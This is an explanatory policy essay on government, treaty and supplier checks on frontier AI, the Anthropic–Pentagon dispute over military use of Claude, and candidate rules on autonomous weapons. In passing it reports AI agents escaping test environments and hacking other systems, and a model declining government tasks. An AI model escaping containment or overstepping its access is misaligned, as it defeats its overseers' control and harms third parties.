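Governments know things about weapons that private evaluators do not, and they can keep test results secret. The UK's AISI tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, but it cannot forbid a release. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement.

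Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, the country now had a licensing system in practice. Voluntary testing can become effectively mandatory if the government is willing to use another law against a model it dislikes.

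The drawback is that nobody outside knows the rules. In September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details. There is a good case for keeping some tests secret, because a published list of questions about pathogens could help a company prepare for the test and could also help an attacker, but that doesn't explain why the standard for passing should be secret too.

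Testing before release also comes late, because a company can use a new model internally for months before selling it. Both the accidents in test environments and the use of AI to build better AI happen during that time.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest legal powers now in force. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). These developers must test the models, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights from theft.

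Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's powers may soon face their first big test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). But under the Act's preamble, developers are expected to manage systemic risks throughout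 a model's life. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers are weakest before release, when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

Opponents of the Act say strict rules will lead companies to release models late in Europe or not at all. Defenders answer that the heaviest duties apply to only a few very large models, and that few developers would give up such a rich market to avoid them.

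### Amodei's plan and the power to block training

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a US law that would go further, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
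- Government agencies, or testers they license, would have to test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could then block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access".
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people.
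- The law would also moderate how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period on a trial basis, but it lasts only 14 days. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei calls this delay substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

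Amodei opposes a complete pause. He thinks AI can be built safely and would bring great benefits, and he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. To address the worry about China, he proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports and remote access to data centres, and stronger protection against the theft of model weights. On the same day, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before exceeding each limit.

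David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while small firms that build custom models cannot. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related objection, pointing out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. If every company has to slow down, Anthropic may keep its lead.

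Sacks's complaint about costs depends on who has to follow the rules. A bill introduced in California on 8 December shows how a law could spare small firms. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that it would apply only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers could devote only a set share of their computing power to frontier research, and would have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. A startup that adapts a small model for hospitals would be exempt. But the exemption leaves a gap, since safety advocates also worry about small open-weight models.

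Amodei's other requests also fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the federal rules. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite. None of this settles Karpf's objection, because a general slowdown could help Anthropic even if Amodei proposed it for honest reasons.

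Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Companies would then pay for the harm their products cause. This works tolerably well for a faulty car but badly for a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage and a court would act only after people had died. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on that, but his criticism of Anthropic is the opposite of Sacks's. He finds even its safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its place in the race pushes others to go faster.

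Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

A national law cannot stop a developer in another country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that agreed to stop advancing towards superintelligence.

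The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³ operations. People could still use today's AI for ordinary purposes.

To enforce these limits, states would have to locate the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI processor, would have to be kept in a registered facility where inspectors could monitor its use. The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms would let a developer reach the same result with less computation and so stay within the computing limit. If a state broke the rules, or refused to join and pursued superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and, as a last resort, military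 force.

Such a treaty would mean giving up much possible progress in medicine and science, and its research ban would criminalize work on certain ideas. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be human extinction. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would pull ahead applies less to a treaty that also binds China, but only if each side can catch the other cheating.

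The larger obstacle, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, is that governments do not want it. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation called for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In July, at the first UN dialogue on governing AI, the Secretary-General urged states to build a global system for doing so. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a diplomatic forum that month, noted that the meeting came as the US and China, the two leading AI powers, were moving further apart.

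Governments have since taken two steps, neither of which would stop a training run. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a check that needs no treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They fear that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals would have strong reasons to prevent either outcome. If each state expects the others to sabotage any attempt, none has much to gain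 by trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The threats would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. It could then use a cyberattack to secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rival powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments spell out the steps in advance, build large data centres far from cities and let each other inspect some of what goes on there.

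Nuclear deterrence worked partly because a missile launch is hard to miss, but progress in AI is much harder to see from outside. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies who count chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or believe one had happened when it had not. A state might then strike too late or attack for no reason. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that large AI projects are difficult to hide from foreign intelligence services, and that deterrence does not need a perfectly precise red line. Their reply makes it plausible that states would notice a very large project, but it does less to rule out false alarms. A mistaken attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start the kind of war that the scheme is supposed to prevent.

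### Where these checks stop short of armed forces

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The preamble's reasons are that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a better framework for AI used with lethal force.

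The Act only partly excludes products with both civilian and military uses. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must still meet the Act's requirements, but the Act does not cover the army's use of it. A targeting program built only for soldiers is entirely exempt. The Commission could therefore fine the developer of a chatbot for failing to report a serious incident, but it could not ask how a European army had used the same chatbot to choose targets. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights also excludes matters of national defence.

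Checks inside AI companies don't cover how customers use the models. A METR evaluator at Anthropic can study how the company trains and tests Claude, but would need the Pentagon's permission, and probably a security clearance, to study how officers use Claude within Maven. The auditors that companies hire under the Accord would face the same problem.

Testing by the US government creates a conflict of interest, because the government that judges whether a model is safe to release is also a major military customer. It has good reason to act if tests show that a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but much less reason to object if a model is good at finding targets. Amodei's plan would give the government more power over companies but would not create an outside check on the government's own use of AI.

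MIRI's treaty would restrict the military more, because its ceiling would apply to an army's training runs as well as a company's. But a model that only recognises vehicles in video takes far less than 10²² operations to train, so it would fall below even the level at which supervision begins. Threats of sabotage would not apply to such models either. *Superintelligence Strategy* encourages states to strengthen their armed forces with AI, as long as they do not try to build a superintelligence that would let them dominate everyone else.

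## Can an AI company keep its models out of weapons?

An army usually has to get a frontier model from the company that built it, and the company can set conditions before providing it. In 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon follow two such conditions and lost its military business. OpenAI, Google and several other companies accepted broader terms.

### What a supplier can control

Most companies start with a usage policy, a list of what customers may and may not do with a model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, calls the company's policy "just a contractual limitation". If a customer breaks the policy, the supplier can end the contract or go to court, but the policy doesn't physically prevent misuse. Companies can also rewrite their policies. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025, Google dropped its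 ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

Training builds refusals into a model's weights, so they are present wherever the model runs. But suppliers adjust these refusals for military customers. For example, Anthropic trained its Claude Gov models to work with classified documents that the ordinary Claude might decline to handle.

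A supplier that runs the model on its own servers has more control because it can screen requests, look for misuse and cut off a customer. It can also send staff to work with the customer, and those staff may see how people use the model.

Anthropic lost most of this control on classified networks, the closed systems that hold secret information. Its models reached the military through other companies' platforms. Once a model was in use there, Anthropic could not run classifiers on it, see what officers asked it, or switch it off. The company could shape the model only before delivery, and the government tested each version before using it. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the Minab school strike, he said he did not know.

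OpenAI negotiated a different arrangement, which it describes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI's models stay in the cloud, the company runs and updates the classifiers, and its employees with security clearances help the military use the system.

| Tool | What it can do | What happens on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and contract | Forbid a use and give the supplier grounds to end the deal | Still binds the customer, but the supplier may never learn of a breach |
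| Refusals trained into the model | Make the model decline a request | Remain in the weights unless someone retrains the model |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Block forbidden requests or report them | Anthropic lost them; OpenAI says it keeps them |
| Control of access | Cut off a customer | Anthropic had no technical means; OpenAI says it could end the contract |
| Staff with clearances | Notice how people use the model | OpenAI's contract provides for them |

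### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 its AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising a later court opinion. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, but it would accept only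 the limits that US law imposes.

Amodei refused on 26 February. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to spying or sabotage. It had also threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it. He also promised to help the military move to another supplier if it dropped Claude.

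The next day Hegseth announced the label on social media. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and the administration told other federal agencies to stop using the company's products. OpenAI completed its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

On 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws. One covers risks to national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers government purchases of information technology more broadly. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered all its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In the meantime the military kept using them. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command was using Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

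### The two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the 2018 act must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A federal district court in California heard the challenge to the label under the older law.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the main measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's account of the ruling, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for constitutionally protected speech and had not given it enough notice or a fair chance to respond. She also found that the law covered sabotage and malicious tampering, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Lin cancelled the label under that law and struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. She also blocked the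 ban covering the rest of the government, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war. But at the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson said of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

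On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk that the 2018 act covers. The majority held that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term he considered essential, not because the company supports regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the ruling leaves the military and its contractors barred from using Claude in defence work.

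The rulings conflict on retaliation and notice, but both can stand because each concerns a different law. Under either ruling, the Pentagon can switch to other suppliers. Lin's ruling mainly protects Anthropic's other business, such as sales to civilian agencies or to a defence contractor's commercial division.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostile intent (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court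 reversed rulings in favour of the government.

### The argument for supplier limits

Anthropic's main argument about weapons is that the technology isn't ready. Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He calls the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and thinks fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he says today's frontier models are too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own and cannot match the judgment of trained soldiers. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon did not accept.

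A developer is well placed to make this argument because it has tested the model and seen it fail. Its warning is also consistent with Simmons-Edler and colleagues' finding that targeting models can fail suddenly when conditions differ from their training data. But unreliability justifies only a temporary limit. As models improve, someone has to decide when they are reliable enough, and Anthropic's contract terms effectively gave the company a say in that decision.

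Anthropic's other argument is that "lawful" permits too much. Amodei's example is surveillance. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. There is a similar gap for weapons. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons (Warren (2026)). A contract that allows every lawful use could therefore allow them, subject to the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change.

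### The argument for leaving it to the state

The government's strongest argument is about who should decide. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget, but neither chose Anthropic's management. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies were making decisions about warfare that are properly the duty of states. She also objected to companies recommending targets, so her criticism extends to the suppliers that signed.

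The government also argues that a supplier's limits could make an operation fail. The Pentagon warned in a March filing that Anthropic could "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" if it disapproved of what the military was doing (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*). Katsas found the prospect of a model shutting down mid-operation "deeply sobering" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

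Anthropic replies that it has no way to reach a model on a classified network. This answers the fear of a remote shutdown well, but it doesn't address refusals already in the weights. According to the majority's opinion, Claude had more than once declined tasks from government users. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation then under way. Government testing before deployment would catch many unwanted refusals, but a rare one might first appear during an attack. A commander could reasonably want a supplier that doesn't create this risk.

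The claim that Anthropic is a threat on the level of a saboteur is more disputed. The company points out that a real saboteur would have accepted the terms quietly. It also argues that the Pentagon could hardly have faced an emergency if it meant to keep using Claude for up to six months. The legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told Lin's court that the label under the older law would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. That exception is odd if the worry is hidden tampering. But the military may need time to replace a product it considers risky, and the majority did not think the government had to prove bad intentions.

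### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI has announced three "red lines" for its military work, which bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified networks, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI's published contract language is narrower than the company's second red line. It allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the military from letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own, but only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted a ban that applied regardless of Pentagon policy.

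OpenAI says a later change in law or policy would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) compares the published wording with Supreme Court precedent and a standard treatise on contracts, and concludes that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The wording gives this conclusion some support. A sentence about testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but the sentence about human control gives no date. OpenAI could still have stronger terms in the unpublished parts of the contract.

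OpenAI puts more weight on its technical protections. It does not allow the military to install its models on "edge devices" such as drones, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed this way. This is probably true of a drone that has to keep working when jamming cuts its radio link. But a model in a data centre could still choose a target and pass the coordinates to a missile that has no AI on board. Preventing that would depend on the classifiers and on OpenAI's staff noticing.

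Through a lawsuit, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contracts with four AI companies. One document describes versions of OpenAI's models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said it was not final. The later contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government has blacked out the text. The Pentagon seems at least to have asked for a model that rarely refuses.

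The same contract provides for OpenAI engineers who "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including military commands. They might notice a forbidden use, but their job is to help the military get the system working, and secrecy rules could keep them from reporting a problem to anyone outside. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section.

Some people doubt the protections are as strong as OpenAI says. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe part of OpenAI's account of the surveillance terms. Carson isn't a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check who is right without the full contract.

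### What Google, xAI and the others agreed to

Much less is public about the other suppliers. Under its 2025 contract, Google is to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, brief officials on how adversaries use AI, and lead seminars on "responsible AI". The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, although The Intercept is still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks. Neither company answered The Intercept's questions.

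On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. The agreements allow "lawful operational use". Warren asked for the full terms and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

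Anthropic's record is less clear-cut than its public position suggests. All four 2025 contracts, including Anthropic's, have the companies refine their models for problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in war at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they impose. "Autonomous systems" could also mean unarmed vehicles or software agents, so the phrase doesn't prove that Anthropic agreed to work on weapons. But the contract shows how closely the company was working with the military before the dispute.

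### Can the military replace a supplier that refuses?

The Pentagon had replacements for Claude almost at once. It reached an agreement with xAI before Anthropic's deadline and one with OpenAI on the day itself. Moving the work took longer. On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days had run out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven, the targeting system, had switched months earlier.

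It is hard to tell whether the military ended up with something worse. Before the dispute, Pentagon officials called Claude "far and away the best" model, according to Anthropic's brief. Michael says Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, and neither has published a comparison. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, but mainly blamed the Pentagon's general AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email.

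Michael also said that relying on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake, and the Pentagon now wants several suppliers. If it gets them, the next company to refuse will have even less influence than Anthropic had, because officers will already be using its competitors' models.

With an open-weight model, a military would not need a willing supplier. Nvidia, one of the eight companies, has published language models that anyone can download (SiliconANGLE, 2026), though it is unclear whether the Pentagon's agreement covers them. A licence might forbid use in weapons, but the developer would be no better able to detect a breach than Anthropic was on a classified network. Open models tend to be somewhat weaker than closed ones, though by AISI's measure they are only a few months behind in cyber skills.

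A military may not need a frontier model for autonomous weapons themselves. Ukrainian developers used retrained public models, and the Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia carried only a small Nvidia computer. A large language model in a data centre is poorly suited to steering a drone. Anthropic was therefore refusing a use for which the military had better alternatives, though that could change if armed forces start using AI agents to direct many drones at once.

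Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions barred officers from using Claude to find and rank targets, the use that has mattered most so far, as long as a person approved each attack. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both, it could have used Claude as it did in the Iran war.

Anthropic's refusal still had some effects. The military had to spend months moving its systems. Within days of signing, OpenAI published part of its contract and tightened the wording on surveillance, which it might not have done if Anthropic had settled quietly. But Anthropic says the label it was given for refusing has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other companies will have noticed.

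A refusal would be harder to get around if every leading company insisted on the same ban. This idea has some support in the industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief backing Anthropic, and OpenAI told the government that it opposed the label. But eight companies signed agreements allowing lawful operational use, and any one of them could supply a model if the others withdrew. Even if every American company refused, Russia could still build drones with resold chips.

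## What could states forbid, and where would the line fall?

A company's refusal binds only that company, while a treaty or national law could bind every supplier and the armed forces. The drafters would have to decide what to forbid. They could ban armed vehicles with nobody aboard, ban AI inside munitions, or require a human decision for every attack. The narrowest rule would only keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wants to ban the most dangerous autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

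To compare these rules, suppose a crew launches a loitering drone, which carries an explosive charge and circles until it finds something to hit. An officer has marked five kilometres of road behind the enemy's front and set the drone to look for military trucks there, but nobody has picked out a particular truck. Then jamming cuts the radio link. A few minutes later, the drone's software labels a vehicle on the road as a military truck. The crew could have set the drone to fly home or crash in a field if it lost contact, but they set it to keep searching and attack.

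| Rule | May the drone attack? | Existing weapons that might need an exemption | What it takes to cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No armed uncrewed vehicles | No, and the crew may not even launch it | Cruise missiles and torpedoes | Fitting a weapon to an ordinary drone |
| No AI in munitions | No, if its recognition software counts as AI | Missiles that recognise targets | Loading a trained model onto a computer already on board |
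| No attack without a human decision | No, if a person must choose each target | Automatic defences on ships and tanks, and mines | Removing a confirmation step |
| Red Cross approach | Probably not | Few, apart from some automatic guns and mines | Enlarging the search area or adding people to the target list |
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Yes | Possibly none | Letting software issue the order |

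### No armed uncrewed vehicles

A treaty could forbid states from arming any vehicle with no person aboard. The American campaign Ban Killer Drones wants a similar treaty against "weaponized drones". Such a rule would outlaw the large Reaper aircraft that US crews fly by satellite, the FPV drones that both sides use in Ukraine, explosive boats and armed ground robots. It would also outlaw armed loitering drones, whether or not they stayed connected to an operator.

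The advantage of this rule is that nobody has to work out who chose a target. But it treats remotely operated weapons the same as autonomous ones. A Reaper drone's crew can watch a house for hours and call off the strike if a child appears. The rule would end that, but it would still let the pilot of a crewed jet bomb the house, even though the pilot has only minutes overhead and good reason to leave. Ukraine would also have to give up a large part of its defence.

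The drafters would have to distinguish drones from missiles, which is difficult. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air mostly by aerodynamic lift. Russia later argued that American armed drones met this definition and were therefore illegal. The United States answered that drones, unlike missiles, come back. That distinction fails for one-way attack drones, many of which are in effect slow, cheap cruise missiles. Exempting everything that flies only once would make loitering drones legal again. Without any exemptions, the treaty would ban the Tomahawk and most torpedoes, and few naval powers would sign it.

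Software alone rarely crosses this line, because arming a vehicle takes hardware. But the hardware can be very simple, and soldiers in Ukraine have hung grenades under camera drones bought in shops. Some aircraft can fly with or without a crew. In February 2022 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter flew with nobody aboard, using a kit that also lets pilots fly it normally. If armed, such a helicopter would be illegal whenever it flew without pilots aboard.

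The rule would not restrict AI in crewed aircraft. A fighter pilot could still release a munition that finds its own target, or attack a target that a program like Maven had ranked first.

### No AI in munitions

A ban on AI in munitions would apply to the part of the weapon that reaches the target. States would agree not to build or use munitions with AI software that recognises or follows targets. The ban would cover terminal guidance in Ukrainian drones and the object-recognition code that investigators found in the Russian drone wreck in Zaporizhzhia.

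Much of a ban's reach would depend on how it defines AI. A narrow definition might cover only models that learn from examples, as nearly all modern image recognition does. The ban would then still allow older weapons that choose targets by fixed rules, such as the Israeli Harpy, which dives at radar emissions, and Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile. Brimstone, in service since 2005, can search an area set before launch and compare radar echoes with a stored description of an armoured vehicle. Both weapons can attack a target that no person has individually chosen.

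A broad definition, covering any software that identifies a target, would include those weapons but also many ordinary guided missiles, including the interceptors that warships fire at incoming missiles. Some interceptors find the target with their own radar in the last seconds, and a navy would insist on an exemption for them. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on many warships, can find an incoming missile by radar and shoot at it without further orders. It would need no exemption, because the computer that picks the target sits on deck and the bullets contain no electronics. So the rule would allow a gun that picks its own targets but forbid a missile that only follows the target a person picked.

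Banning terminal guidance could also make some attacks less accurate. If jamming cuts the link after a pilot has marked a truck, a drone without guidance may hit whatever is in its path. Supporters of a ban could reply that software that follows one truck differs little from software that searches for the next, and that a complete ban on the technology would be easier to keep than a ban on one use of it.

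They are right that the step is small, but this also makes the ban easy to evade. A drone needs a camera for its pilot and may carry a computer for navigation. If that computer is powerful enough, the drone could leave the factory without AI and a soldier could turn it into a banned weapon an hour before launch by copying a file of weights onto it. To prevent this, states would have to limit the computers themselves, which they also use for many other tasks.

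The loitering drone breaks the rule if its truck recognition comes from a trained model. It would break the rule even if it had kept its link and an officer had approved the truck as a target on a screen. A drone that had no recognition software on board and flew to fixed coordinates after losing contact would be legal, even though it would hit whatever was there when it arrived.

### No attack without a human decision

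Campaigners and many governments have in mind a rule about how people use a weapon, not about its parts. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and that armed forces cannot use in compliance with the law of war. A stricter version would forbid any attack unless a person had chosen that particular target.

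The strict version would make the Harpy illegal in its normal use. It would also forbid the trial near Bakhmut that a Ukrainian developer described, in which drones searched an area after losing contact. Remotely operated drones would stay legal, as would terminal guidance if the pilot marked the target.

It would also ban some of the least controversial automatic weapons. In the law of war, "attacks" are "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a ship that shoots at an incoming missile is arguably attacking it. A missile near the speed of sound covers its last three kilometres in about ten seconds. When several arrive together, nobody can examine each one in that time, so the Phalanx and similar ship-mounted guns would need an exemption, as would systems that protect tanks by shooting at incoming rockets. Mines are harder to deal with. A naval mine attacks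 whichever ship sets it off, perhaps weeks after it was laid, and no person chooses the ship.

An exemption for defensive weapons seems reasonable, since they mostly shoot at objects with nobody inside. But it would have to specify what they may shoot at and whether someone must be able to stop them, because they can also kill people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software.

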